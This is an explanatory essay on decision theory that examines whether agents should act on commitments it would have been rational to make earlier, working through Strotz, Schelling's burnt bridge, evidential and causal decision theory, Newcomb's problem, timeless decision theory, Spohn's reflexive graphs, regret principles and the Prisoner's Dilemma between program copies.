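# Acting now on commitments it would have been rational to make earlier

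## What it means to act on a commitment one never made

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome depends on things the agent does not fully know or control. Most decision theorists look for the best act available to the agent, given what it knows now. Some instead think an agent should work out which commitments it would have been rational to make earlier, and keep those commitments now even if it never made them. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where much of this work first appeared, describe the aim as detecting rational precommitments in retrospect and acting on them now.

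The view is appealing because agents who can commit themselves in advance often do better than agents who cannot, and it seems arbitrary that so much should depend on whether an agent had a way to commit. It is also odd, because people are not normally bound by promises they never made.

### Commitments that people do make

A precommitment is a step an agent takes now that fixes or constrains what it will do later. The classic example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens and survive. He knows their song will make him want to steer for the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

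Strotz (1955) opened *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, an analysis of saving and spending, with those lines from the Odyssey. He imagined a person who plans consumption over many years and weights each future pleasure by how far away it is. Suppose a pleasure today counts in full, a pleasure tomorrow counts for half, and a pleasure the day after counts for four tenths. On Monday this person prefers 15 units of pleasure on Wednesday to 10 units on Tuesday, by 6 to 5. On Tuesday the same person prefers the 10 units at once, by 10 to 7.5, though nothing unexpected has happened in between. Strotz showed that only discounting at a constant rate, where a pleasure *t* days away has the weight *k* to the power *t*, rules out such reversals.

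Someone who foresees the reversal can precommit, either by removing the tempting option or by attaching a penalty to it. Alternatively, they can give up on the ideal plan and pick the best plan they will actually carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning. He found many examples of precommitment in ordinary life, including Christmas savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to spread a nine-month salary over twelve months at the cost of some interest. He thought that people would bind themselves far more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities, but because they are unsure, they also pay to keep their options open.

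At about the same time, the economist Thomas Schelling described a different use for the same device. A negotiator can make an offer or a threat more credible by giving up some of his options. If a general burns the bridge behind his army, it can no longer retreat, and an enemy who sees the smoke has to expect a fight. Unlike Ulysses, who protects himself from a later self with different desires, the general may want exactly the same things before and after. He benefits only because burning the bridge changes what the enemy expects.

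Suppose a day without an attack is worth 0 to the general, a retreat −10 and a battle −30. The enemy has a 10% chance of attacking if it expects him to stand and a 90% chance if it expects him to retreat. Burning the bridge then has an expected value of 0.1 × −30 = −3. Leaving it intact and retreating if attacked has an expected value of 0.9 × −10 = −9, so he should burn it.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, taking the term "binding" from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, describes a person who binds themselves as turning their future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without weighing anything up. Hardly anyone disputes that an agent should use such binding if it is available before anyone has made a forecast.

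### The general who left the bridge standing

Suppose the general never burned the bridge, perhaps because he didn't think of it or had no means to. The enemy's scouts have judged his character from what deserters told them, and the enemy has attacked. He would lose 10 by retreating and 30 by fighting. A commitment to stand would have been worth making, but he did not make it. This is a hypothetical precommitment, and the question is whether it gives him any reason to stand now.

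It matters that this is his last battle, because if he had more campaigns ahead of him, standing today could deter later enemies, and an ordinary calculation of consequences could favour it. Concern for reputation explains much real steadfastness without any new theory. The dispute is about what reason he has to stand, if any, when doing so brings no future rewards.

Some cases fall between an irreversible commitment and no commitment at all. LessWrong's reference entry on precommitment, whose lead author is Chris_Leong, distinguishes formal from effective precommitment. In formal precommitment, an agent takes visible steps such as making a public statement, putting down a deposit or changing its own source code. Effective precommitment rests on the idea that in a deterministic universe an agent is already committed to whatever it will do, and an observer with enough detail could predict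 it. On this account, a commitment works if the forecaster can detect it and the agent follows through. Commitments backed by physical restraints or penalties are just easier to detect.

Effective precommitment helps to explain how an unbound general could deter anyone, but it does not establish that he should stand his ground. It depends only on what an agent will do, so a general who is going to run is effectively precommitted to running. A hypothetical precommitment is one it would have been rational to make in advance, and the agent's actual character may not match it.

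### Two ways to value an act

Defining "rational to fix in advance" requires a standard for valuing options. The usual standard is expected utility, the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The two main theories differ over which probability to use.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT) the agent uses the probability of the outcome given that it performs the act, and so chooses the act that would be the best news:

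EDT value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Under causal decision theory (CDT) the agent counts only what the act would bring about:

CDT value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) × U(*o*)

The symbol do(*a*) comes from the mathematics of causal graphs, which are diagrams where each variable is a node and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Observing a variable tells you something about its causes as well as its effects. An intervention sets the variable's value from outside, which is represented by cutting every arrow that leads into it. For example, someone who sees gold trading at $100 an ounce gets evidence about supply and demand, but a government that fixes the price at $100 learns nothing about either from that price.

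The smoking lesion is the standard example of the difference between EDT and CDT. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer. The causal graph then has one arrow from the lesion to smoking and another from the lesion to cancer. Half the population has the lesion, and 80% of those people smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. The lesion leads to cancer half the time, and nothing else causes cancer. So 40% of smokers get cancer, compared with 10% of non-smokers. If smoking is worth 10 and cancer −100, EDT gives smoking a value of 10 − 40 = −30 and abstaining a value of −10, so an agent who follows EDT abstains. To apply CDT, we cut the arrow from the lesion to smoking. The chance of cancer is then 25% whatever the agent does, so smoking has a value of −15 and abstaining −25, and an agent who follows CDT smokes.

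Most people side with CDT here, though defenders of EDT have a reasonable reply. If the lesion works through a craving, an agent who has noticed the craving learns nothing more about the lesion from the act of smoking, so EDT also favours smoking once the agent takes the craving into account. On this reply, the population figures were the wrong probabilities to use. Critics answer that EDT does not specify which correlations survive deliberation, while a causal graph makes the assumption explicit. The two theories disagree when an act is correlated with something it does not cause, as the general's act is with the enemy's forecast.

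### The rule

Three more terms are enough to state the idea as a rule. A policy assigns an act to each observation the agent might make, for example "if they attack, stand; if they do not, stay in camp". The vantage point is the earlier moment from which the agent judges policies. A judgement is ex ante if it rests on the beliefs held before the relevant observation. The rule then has two steps:

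1. Find the policy π that maximises Σ P₀(*o* | π) × U(*o*), where P₀ stands for the agent's beliefs at the vantage point.
2. Having observed *x*, perform the act that this policy assigns to *x*.

As written, the formula is evidential; a causal version replaces π with do(π). Under the more familiar procedure, an agent first updates on *x* and then picks the act with the highest expected utility given *x*. If the general facing an attack updates first, he retreats, because retreating is worth −10 and standing −30. If the vantage point is before the scouts decided, the two-step rule tells him to stand, because the comparison is the same as in the burnt-bridge case, with −3 for standing and −9 for retreating.

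The rule allows the general to take into account what he sees. A policy can assign one act to an attack by a cautious enemy and another to an attack by a fanatic whom no reputation would have deterred. But an updated calculation excludes the possibility of no attack, because the general now knows that one came. The rule keeps that possibility at its old probability, and it is his whole reason for standing.

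Strotz rejected this way of thinking. He argued that it is not rational to keep obeying a plan "just because it was optimal when viewed at an earlier date" if some other plan is optimal now. His argument only partly applies to the general. Strotz was writing about people whose weighting of the future shifts as time passes, so that today's person has different preferences from yesterday's and no evident duty to serve them. The general's utilities have not changed, only what he knows and what he can still influence. This leaves more room to say that his earlier judgement was about his own good. Still, the principle behind the objection applies more widely. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, observes that standard decision theory requires agents to privilege the perspective of the present, meaning the time of decision, and anyone who accepts the rule has to deny this requirement.

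Schwarz separates plans that are rational to choose, if one could choose a whole plan at once, from plans that are rational to implement, in the sense that the agent could rationally take each step when it comes. He finds that, in a variant of a betting problem due to Ahmed, an attractive form of CDT violates the intuitive principle that any plan that is rational to choose is also rational to implement. So a causal decision theorist may accept that standing was the best plan and that retreating is now the rational act, and see no contradiction. A defender of the rule thinks it is a mistake to accept both.

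*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* starts from the agreed premise that one should precommit where it helps, and concludes that everyone should make a single blanket commitment today to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. The post presents this as close to a tautology. It also allows that the resulting acts may be irrational taken one at a time, and treats keeping the commitment as a kind of loyalty to one's past self. The argument is strong for forecasts that nobody has made yet, and a causal decision theorist can accept much of it, because a change of character today can affect later forecasts. But nothing the agent does today can affect forecasts already made. The post replies that nobody has been predicting ordinary people closely enough for this to matter. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do if such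 a prediction had been made. An agent who adopts the blanket commitment has also really made a commitment, though one with unspecified content, and the post openly postpones saying what would have been "good to have precommitted to".

### What the rule leaves open

That work consists of answering three questions. Until an agent has answered them, it can fully accept the rule and still not know what to do.

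The general could judge policies from that morning, from the week before the deserters talked, or from the day he took his commission. With each step back, he has to consider more outcomes that he now knows will not occur, which gives him more reasons to make sacrifices for their sake. He also has less information to judge with. The same post quotes Demski and Garrabrant's summary of updateless decision theory (UDT), the view that one should follow the policy that looked best before one's observations came in. They say one should do "whatever would have seemed wisest before", but the phrase doesn't specify before what. A contribution to the discussion of *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* chooses a very early point. It has the agent commit early in "logical time", an ordering based on which reasoning comes before which rather than on the clock, so that even a predictor with little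 computing power can know what the agent will do.

Whether a commitment would have been rational can depend on the decision theory used to judge it. Suppose the vantage point is the morning of the battle, when the scouts have already reported but the general has not learned what they wrote. By CDT, a resolution to stand cannot change the report. If he puts the chance of attack at 50% either way, standing is worth −15 and retreating −5, so committing to stand is not rational from that vantage point. By EDT, the resolution may still be evidence that the deserters said something favorable, and if the correlation is as strong as in the original numbers, standing wins by −3 to −9. From a vantage point a week earlier, the two theories agree, because a commitment made then would have caused a different report. How much the choice of theory matters therefore depends on the vantage point, but *Reframing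 LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* treats that choice as separate from updatelessness, the practice of judging by earlier beliefs.

**Does the present act fall under the commitment?** When someone is tied up or has made a written promise, the rope or the text determines which acts are covered. A commitment nobody made has neither, so something else must determine whether it covers the present act. The general benefits from a policy of standing only if the scouts' forecast tracked how he actually decides in situations like this one. If the deserters were describing another officer, the policy would not benefit him, even judged in advance. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* represents the decision-maker as a computation that may be correlated with others, so that the agent chooses as if determining the computation's output wherever it occurs. A later proposal from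 LessWrong calls two decisions "entangled" when the same procedure settles both. Some such test is also needed in practice, because a stranger who explains what bargain one would have accepted if asked earlier is usually running a scam.

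## Newcomb's problem: one-boxing without having been bound beforehand

The general's enemy had only a rough impression of his character. Newcomb's problem replaces the enemy with a predictor who is almost always right, and the rest of the story with a choice between sums of money. Donovan's lecture slides, *Causal vs. evidential decision theory*, credit the problem to the physicist William Newcomb in the 1960s. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

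A player faces two boxes. A transparent one contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor forecast the player's choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. The predictor has since left, so the contents cannot change. The player knows all this, and knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers.

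Using those percentages, the two policies have these expected values:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

EDT assigns these values because it uses the probability that the box is full given each choice. On this calculation, one-boxing has the higher expected value at any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

Under CDT, by contrast, nothing the player does now affects the probability *p* that the million is in the box. One-boxing is therefore worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Yudkowsky makes the same argument without probabilities. A player who knew the box was full would prefer $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and a player who knew it was empty would prefer $1,000 to nothing, so two-boxing is better either way.

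The two-step rule clearly recommends one-boxing if its vantage point is before the predictor studied the player. Adopting a one-boxing policy then would have caused a favourable forecast, so the causal and evidential versions of the rule both give one-boxing an expected payoff of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. But the player made no such commitment, and the boxes are already on the table.

### The same pill on Monday and on Wednesday

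Suppose a pill makes whoever swallows it a one-boxer. The predictor will examine the player on Tuesday, and the player will choose on Wednesday. On Monday, a player who follows CDT should be willing to buy the pill at any price below $979,000, because swallowing it will cause the predictor to find a one-boxer, which raises the player's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000.

On Wednesday the same player should refuse the pill even if it is free, because the prediction has already been made and the pill can now only make the player forgo $1,000. A player who took it on Monday should be willing on Wednesday to pay up to $1,000 for an antidote. A good predictor would foresee the antidote's use, so the pill is worth buying on Monday only if no antidote will be available on Wednesday. The pill is valuable because it prevents the player from taking both boxes on Wednesday, which CDT will then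 recommend.

Unlike Strotz's impatient consumer, the player has the same tastes as before. The player has also learned nothing about the contents of the box, whereas the general had learned that the enemy was attacking. The only change is that the player can no longer influence the forecast. A causal decision theorist can therefore defend both judgements, because each correctly counts the effects the pill would have when swallowed. Yudkowsky's short summary of his theory, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, nevertheless treats the need for such devices as a defect, "an expensive retreat to second-best". He wants a theory to be reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent who follows it would not want to replace it.

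### An agent that can rewrite itself

A computer program might not need a pill, because it could edit its own code. According to *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a CDT agent that did so would end up following a "crippled and inelegant" version of Yudkowsky's theory. The dispute may therefore still matter in practice, even if such an agent could turn itself into a one-boxer.

To see why, suppose the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday. One predictor copied its code on Monday and another will copy it on Wednesday, and on Friday each will present its own pair of boxes. The new code will affect the second predictor's forecast, so the agent should program itself to one-box in that game. But nothing it writes on Tuesday can affect what the first predictor copied on Monday, so one-boxing in the first predictor's game would just cost the agent $1,000. By CDT's standard, then, the best new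 program two-boxes against any predictor whose information predates the rewrite.

If the first predictor can work out from Monday's code that the agent will do this, the agent can expect $11,000 from the first game and $990,000 from the second, or $1,001,000 in all. An agent already disposed to one-box in both could expect $1,980,000. The important date is when the predictor collected its information, because the agent can no more influence a forecast made on Thursday from Monday's copy than one made on Monday.

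So on Friday the rewritten agent faces two identical pairs of boxes, with identical odds, and treats them differently because of the date on a copy. A causal decision theorist will say this is right, since the date separates what the agent could influence from what it couldn't. But someone who wants agents to act on the commitments it would have been rational to make earlier wants one-boxing in both games. In the first game, that means honouring a commitment the agent would have had to make before Monday and did not make. CDT gives an agent who starts thinking about it on Tuesday no reason to do so, however freely it can rewrite itself.

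### Choosing the output of a computation

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) starts from a problem about calculators. Suppose one calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both computing 123 × 456, and an observer knows the physical state of each but hasn't done the multiplication. In a standard causal graph, once the observer knows all the causes of the two displays, neither display should provide any further information about the other. But an observer who learns that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088 will conclude that the one on Venus does too.

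Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, works through a similar example with a Mayan device of cords and pegs and a Chinese abacus. Both multiply the same pair of large numbers, and the observer wants to know whether the third digit of the answer is even. If the abacus shows an odd digit, the standard graph still gives a 50% chance that the Mayan device shows an even one, when the right figure is effectively zero. Separating each machine's state from its output and adding a possible common physical cause doesn't help, because knowing the two states makes the outputs independent again. Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a logical node for the unknown result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display.

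TDT applies this to the agent's own decision. For Newcomb's problem, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw the ordinary causal graph, with arrows from the act and the prediction to the payoff.
2. Add a logical node for the output of the computation by which the player decides. The player doesn't know this output until the deliberation is over, just as the observer doesn't know the product.
3. Draw an arrow from this node to the act, because the player carries out the result, and another to the prediction, because the predictor modelled the same computation. The second arrow is 99% reliable.
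4. Cut any arrows that lead into the logical node, set it first to "one-box" and then to "two-box", and compare the expected utilities.

In the notation used for EDT and CDT, with *C* for the logical node:

TDT value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | do(*C* = *a*)) × U(*o*)

Setting *C* to "one-box" produces one-boxing and, with 99% probability, a forecast of one-boxing, so its expected value is $990,000. Setting *C* to "two-box" has an expected value of $11,000. A CDT agent instead intervenes on the act itself, which cuts the arrow from *C* to the act and so breaks the act's connection with the forecast.

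The smoking lesion problem shows how TDT differs from EDT. The agent's computation does not cause the lesion, so setting the computation's output to "smoke" leaves the chance of cancer unchanged, and a TDT agent smokes. The agent therefore acts as CDT recommends here and as EDT recommends in Newcomb's problem, in both cases because it considers only what depends on the output of its computation.

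A logical node has no date. The output of a decision procedure is neither earlier nor later than the forecast, just as the product of 123 and 456 is neither earlier nor later than the displays that show it. A TDT agent can therefore one-box without having committed itself, or even heard of the game, beforehand. It would one-box against both predictors in the Monday and Wednesday example, provided Monday's copy already implemented the same computation. The retrospective rule was meant to give this result, but TDT's calculation doesn't involve a vantage point.

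A lot depends on the third step. Suppose the predictor ignored how the player thinks and went by nationality, because nearly everyone from one country one-boxes and nearly everyone from another two-boxes. The forecasts could still be 99% accurate, but the graph would have no arrow from the player's computation to the prediction, so a TDT agent should take both boxes. Most realistic forecasters fall between this one and a predictor who runs an exact copy of the player. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists as unfinished the treatment of computations that reason about other computations without simulating them exactly, as a skilled human judge of character presumably does. The LessWrong proposal about entangled decisions adds a test for when two nodes belong to the same computation, and it also yields one-boxing in Newcomb's problem if the graph represents the predictor's model in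 the right way. Functional decision theory (FDT), which has since replaced TDT, keeps the central idea of choosing an output wherever it occurs.

The fourth step also raises a philosophical difficulty. A given computation on a given input has only one possible output. If the player's computation yields "one-box", supposing that it yields "two-box" is like supposing that 123 × 456 is 56,086 instead of 56,088. Yudkowsky accepts this and speaks of uncertainty over impossible possible worlds. A causal decision theorist can fairly ask why a choice should depend on what would follow from a mathematical falsehood, when we could instead suppose only that the player's hand moves differently.

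### Spohn's route within causal decision theory

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) reaches one-boxing without any logical nodes. He had been a two-boxer since 1976 and still considers himself a causal decision theorist. He objects that the usual graph has a node for the act of taking one box or two, but none for the decision, meaning the complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention and leads to the act. He adds this decision node and calls the result a reflexive decision graph, in which the agent's picture of the world includes the agent's own deciding.

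The forecast and the act are strongly correlated and neither causes the other, so they must have a common cause. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that some unknown factor influences both the forecast and the decision, and that the decision then produces the act. A player who knows their decision learns nothing more about that factor from the act, much as a smoker who has noticed the craving learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking. Once the decision is known, the act and the forecast are no longer correlated, so Eells concluded that the player should take both boxes.

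Spohn suggests instead that the decision is the common cause of the act and the prediction. Deciding to one-box then causes both the one-boxing and, nearly always, a forecast of it. All the arrows in this causal graph point forward in time, so a causal decision theorist can accept it and should decide to one-box. He compares this to a variant of the smoking case in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. Anyone who knew this would have a good causal reason not to have the desire.

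Deleting the decision node from Spohn's graph replaces it with a direct arrow from the act to the prediction. He describes this as a "shadow arrow", the trace of a common cause that the smaller graph no longer shows, though it looks like backwards causation. His formal work consists mostly of rules for deleting nodes. Deleting the decision node also lets him keep a principle he regards as essential to CDT, that agents should not use probabilities for the acts they are deciding about. The reflexive graph contains such probabilities, but they drop out with the decision node, and one-boxing is still the better choice in the smaller graph.

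For this to work, the decision has to come before the forecast. In the usual story, the player first hears about the game when standing in front of the boxes, which seems too late. Spohn replies that a rational player may have been committed to one-boxing all along and finds this out by deliberating. He points out that people hold many beliefs they have never considered, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. In the terms of the previous section, he is claiming that the commitment is actual rather than hypothetical, because being rational includes having made it.

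*Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, a LessWrong post, discusses theories that let agents use information about their own future decisions. One commenter objects that Spohn assumes without argument that people can precommit. If they can, the commenter says, CDT obviously favours one-boxing, but then they decide nothing in front of the boxes and act as if under hypnosis. If they can't, an earlier resolution is just a suggestion from their past selves, and they still have to make the real decision in the present. Others reply that a program can easily store a decision and look it up later, and that people carry out earlier resolutions all the time. One describes resting partway through a journey so that his determination to cover 100 miles could overcome his fatigue. The objector grants that an AI might be able to precommit, but insists that the traveller made his final decision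 at the resting place.

The replies are convincing about programs and fairly convincing about people, but they concern agents who did decide something earlier. Spohn needs a commitment that the player may never have consciously made. Suppose a player deliberates in front of the boxes and finds no commitment to one-box, or finds a settled inclination to take both. The predictor has already responded to whatever was there to detect. A decision made now comes too late to have caused the forecast, so by Spohn's own causal standard this player should take both boxes. His argument shows why it is good to be a one-boxer already, and how such a person can one-box without regarding it as a mistake. It offers someone who has yet to decide no more than the Monday pill did. TDT avoids this limitation because its node has no date, but it requires reasoning about impossible outputs.

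### If two-boxers are rational, why aren't they rich?

*The philosopher's paradox* has a contestant put the simplest case for one-boxing. In that paper, she takes one box because she needs the money and most people who do so win the million, while another contestant's classmates scoff at her decision. David Lewis gave the challenge to two-boxers its name in the title of a 1981 paper, "Why Ain'cha Rich?" Here is what should happen if 1,000 people make each choice:

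| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get nothing | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers point to the average winnings. Two-boxers compare people who faced the same boxes, and in each case those who took both got $1,000 more. They say the averages differ because the predictor gave the two groups different opportunities. Most people who took both boxes were choosing between $1,000 and nothing, while most who took one box were choosing between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000 and took the smaller sum. In the two-boxers' view, the predictor rewards people for being irrational, and a rational person can't do anything about that once the boxes are in place.

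*Newcomb University* discusses the same defence for a related case in which the agent gets electric shocks. If every outcome available to the agent involves a shock, there is nothing embarrassing about choosing the milder one. Critics can answer with a different notion of what is available, so that each side maximises over its own list of possible outcomes. A comment on *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency* shows how this changes the best choice. The most a player can get is $1,001,000, by two-boxing, if the choice can differ from the forecast, but $1,000,000, by one-boxing, if the choice has to match it.

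Yudkowsky has a good reply to the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality. The payoff depends only on the player's choice, not on the reasoning behind it. Someone who one-boxes out of a dislike of transparent containers gets the million too, and so would a causal decision theorist who happened to one-box. Two-boxers can accept this and say that the predictor rewards a choice that is wrong by the time anyone makes it. Schwarz argues this way about a version in which both boxes are transparent. He holds that two-boxing is rational there, while accepting that nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box leaves with a million. He reads Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares as judging a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. One can agree that one-boxing is a good pattern by that standard and still deny that the act is rational. Spohn gave the two-boxer's answer for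 decades and now finds it "self-pitying".

Wealth is also an awkward standard for TDT's defenders. In the discussion of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a commenter describes a game in which two programs each either cooperate or defect. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets nothing. Omega, the usual name for the predictor in these stories, has programs that run TDT and invites someone to submit another. Omega's programs can read the new program's code, but in each match they assign a 50% chance to facing it and a 50% chance to facing each other.

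If the newcomer runs CDT, it will defect whatever happens. Each of Omega's programs can then expect 2.5 from cooperating, since half the time it meets its fellow and gets 5, and half the time it meets the newcomer and gets nothing. If it defects, its fellow will too, and it gets 1. So it cooperates, and the CDT program gets 6 when they meet. A TDT program submitted in its place would cooperate like the others and get 5. Yudkowsky answers that TDT was only meant for problems where the payoff depends on the agent's decision and not on the algorithm that produces it. Here Omega's programs respond to how the newcomer's decision depends on theirs. The answer is fair, but it weakens the argument that one-boxing is rational because one-boxers end up richer. That argument can only settle the dispute if both sides agree on which problems count, and a two-boxer has no reason to accept a class of problems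 chosen so that one-boxing wins.

### Regret

The LessWrong proposal about entangled decisions defines rationality as minimising regret, which seems to avoid this difficulty. Agents should choose decision procedures that bring them as close as possible to winning what they will later know they could have won. By this standard, a two-boxer who goes home with $1,000 has a lot to regret.

But regret can also support two-boxing. In *An immediate regret principle*, Pruss (2025) considers the principle that a decision is irrational if merely learning that you have made it makes it rational to regret it. One-boxing violates this principle and two-boxing does not, because a one-boxer can see the $1,000 they have passed up. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, the case for two-boxing similarly rests on a rule against choosing any act that you know leaves you worse off than some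 identifiable alternative. Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports that rule for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts, where CDT appears to violate it.

Pruss then gives a case in which settling on either choice gives the player reason to prefer the other. There are two opaque boxes, A and B, and the player may take only one. A predictor has put $1,000 in whichever box it expected the player to leave. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, a player who settles on A has reason to think the money is probably in B, so A has an expected value of $400 and B $600. If the player settles on B, these values are reversed. The case is realistic, since a friend could easily guess this well.

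Pruss is inclined to conclude that the principle is false. He suggests replacing it with a weaker one, on which if a decision is rational, learning of it cannot make regret rationally required. If choosing A and choosing B are each neither rational nor irrational, the two-box case does not refute this weaker principle. In Newcomb's problem, the weaker principle implies that one-boxing is not rational but, unlike the original, does not show that two-boxing is.

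Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, defends CDT against similar examples by the philosopher Andy Egan, in which agents know they will regret whatever they choose. He argues that Egan has them make binding choices before using all the available information about what their acts would cause. In Pruss's case, a player leaning towards A can treat that leaning as evidence that the money is in B, and should keep reconsidering until the two boxes look equally good. The player may still regret picking either box, but that regret would be based on evidence provided by the pick itself.

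Pruss's case is a weaker objection to the LessWrong definition, which requires only as little regret as possible. If the player can only choose outright, A and B lead to equal regret, so either is acceptable. If the player can toss a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee, the expected winnings rise from $400 to $500, and seeing the result gives the player no reason to think the money is in the other box. By this definition, the player should therefore toss the coin, which seems sensible.

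A test based on regret is harder to apply to Newcomb's problem itself. If regret means comparing the act with other acts while the contents of the boxes stay fixed, the one-boxer could always have got $1,000 more and the two-boxer has nothing to regret. If it means comparing the agent's decision procedure with other procedures, to which the predictor would have responded differently, the two-boxer could have expected $979,000 more. The LessWrong definition applies to procedures, so it favours one-boxing, but a two-boxer who denies that the procedure was still open to choice will not accept that comparison as the relevant one.

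## The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies: defining when two decisions are entangled

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, nobody predicts anything. Two runs of one program sit in separate rooms, each chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can send the other a message. *Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* gives the game these payoffs:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
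|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 each | 0 for the player, 3 for the copy |
| Player defects | 3 for the player, 0 for the copy | 1 each |

Suppose the program is deterministic, both runs have the same inputs, and each cares only about its own score. Defecting earns 3 points instead of 2 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects, so an agent that follows CDT defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would have gotten by both cooperating.

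The case for cooperating is that the two runs always make the same choice, which rules out the scores of 3 and 0 and leaves a choice between 2 and 1. Cooperating can still be better when the match is imperfect. If the other player makes the same choice with probability *q*, the expected value under EDT is 2*q* for cooperating and *q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q* for defecting, so cooperating is better whenever *q* is above 75%.

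The disagreement remains if the players can toss coins. If both copies cooperate with probability *p*, using separate coins, each can expect 1 + *p* points, so raising *p* always helps. If the copy's probability stays at *r* whatever the player does, the player can expect 1 + 2*r* − *p* points, which falls as *p* rises. A causal decision theorist uses the second formula, because the player's choice does not cause the copy's.

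The two-step rule favours cooperation if its vantage point is before the copying. Suppose a program learns on Monday that someone will copy it on Tuesday and that the two copies will play on Wednesday. CDT itself then recommends that the program give itself a rule to cooperate with its copy, because both players will have the rule and each will score 2 instead of 1. A program that first hears of the game on Wednesday has missed this chance, like the player who never took Monday's pill.

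Some copies never had an earlier chance to commit. If a manufacturer installs one program in two new machines and starts the game at once, neither machine existed when a commitment would have helped. We could judge from the manufacturer's point of view, but the manufacturer may have different goals from the machines, and it's a stretch to call its commitment one that they would have been rational to make. The LessWrong proposal about entangled decisions starts from the same intuition as the rule, but its formal definitions don't mention an earlier moment and depend only on whether the same procedure settles both decisions.

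### Correlation without a signal

The proposal takes the term "entanglement" from quantum physics. Two particles that have interacted can give correlated results when physicists measure them far apart. The correlation comes from the earlier interaction, and neither measurement sends a signal to the other. Similarly, the agent's state when the predictor examined it causes both the forecast and the later choice, and the program copied on Tuesday causes both moves on Wednesday, so nothing has to travel backwards in time or between the rooms.

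The comparison works up to this point, but it fails to capture how the shared past produces the correlation. Schwarz's *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)* describes an experiment in which a source sends two entangled particles to detectors A and B. Each detector has a switch with three settings and outputs either yes or no. According to Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper's *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, the outputs always match when the settings are the same, but only 25% of the time when the settings differ.

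Suppose each pair of particles carried a common list of answers, one for each setting, as two copies carry a common program. Each list has three entries and only two possible answers, so at least two entries must be the same. A list such as yes-yes-no gives matching outputs for one of the three pairs of different settings, and yes-yes-yes gives them for all three. So if the lists don't depend on which settings the experimenters will choose, the outputs should match at least a third of the time, averaged over the three pairs. The observed figure of 25% is too low for any mixture of such lists. This is a simple version of a theorem that the physicist John Bell published in 1964.

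Two copies of a program could therefore never reproduce the particles' results, because the copies have only shared instructions. According to the proposal, the particles' results are samples from a joint probability distribution created by their interaction, and there is no paradox in this. But the distribution depends on the settings at both distant detectors, which an ordinary common cause can't explain. A commenter makes the same point about graphs, noting that a graph with a hidden common cause behind the two outputs implies an inequality that experiments violate.

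The particles also differ from the copies because nobody chooses a detector's output, which is yes half the time and no the other half, whereas a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma is deliberating about the output that the copy will share. So the analogy shows how two decisions can be correlated without a signal, but it doesn't establish whether a player should treat the copy's move as something to choose.

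### Weak and strong entanglement

The proposal defines an agent as a function that takes a set of beliefs and a decision and returns an action:

A(*b*, *d*) = *a*

The beliefs *b* include what the agent has observed and its understanding of how the world works. The decision *d* is the problem it faces, such as whether to cooperate in this game. Two agents with different bodies and histories can implement the same function.

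The proposal states its definitions in Coq, a program for writing proofs that a computer can check. In ordinary notation, reconstructed from its prose rather than its code, agents A₁ and A₂ facing equivalent decisions *d*₁ and *d*₂ are entangled in the weak sense when:

A₁(*b*, *d*₁) = A₂(*b*, *d*₂) for every possible set of beliefs *b*

In words, each would have done what the other does if they had traded places and beliefs. Any difference between their actual choices comes from a difference in what they believe. The strong definition covers all decisions at once:

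A₁(*b*, *d*) = A₂(*b*, *d*) for every *b* and every decision *d*

Suppose two programs handle the Prisoner's Dilemma in the same way, but one likes chocolate and the other hates it. They are weakly entangled over this game but not strongly entangled, because they would act differently if offered chocolate. Strong entanglement requires the same algorithm with the same values, but it can connect two runs of one agent that face different decisions, which the weak definition leaves separate. To handle the counterfactual mugging, the proposal needs this connection between different decisions and also a third definition, which gives up transitivity.

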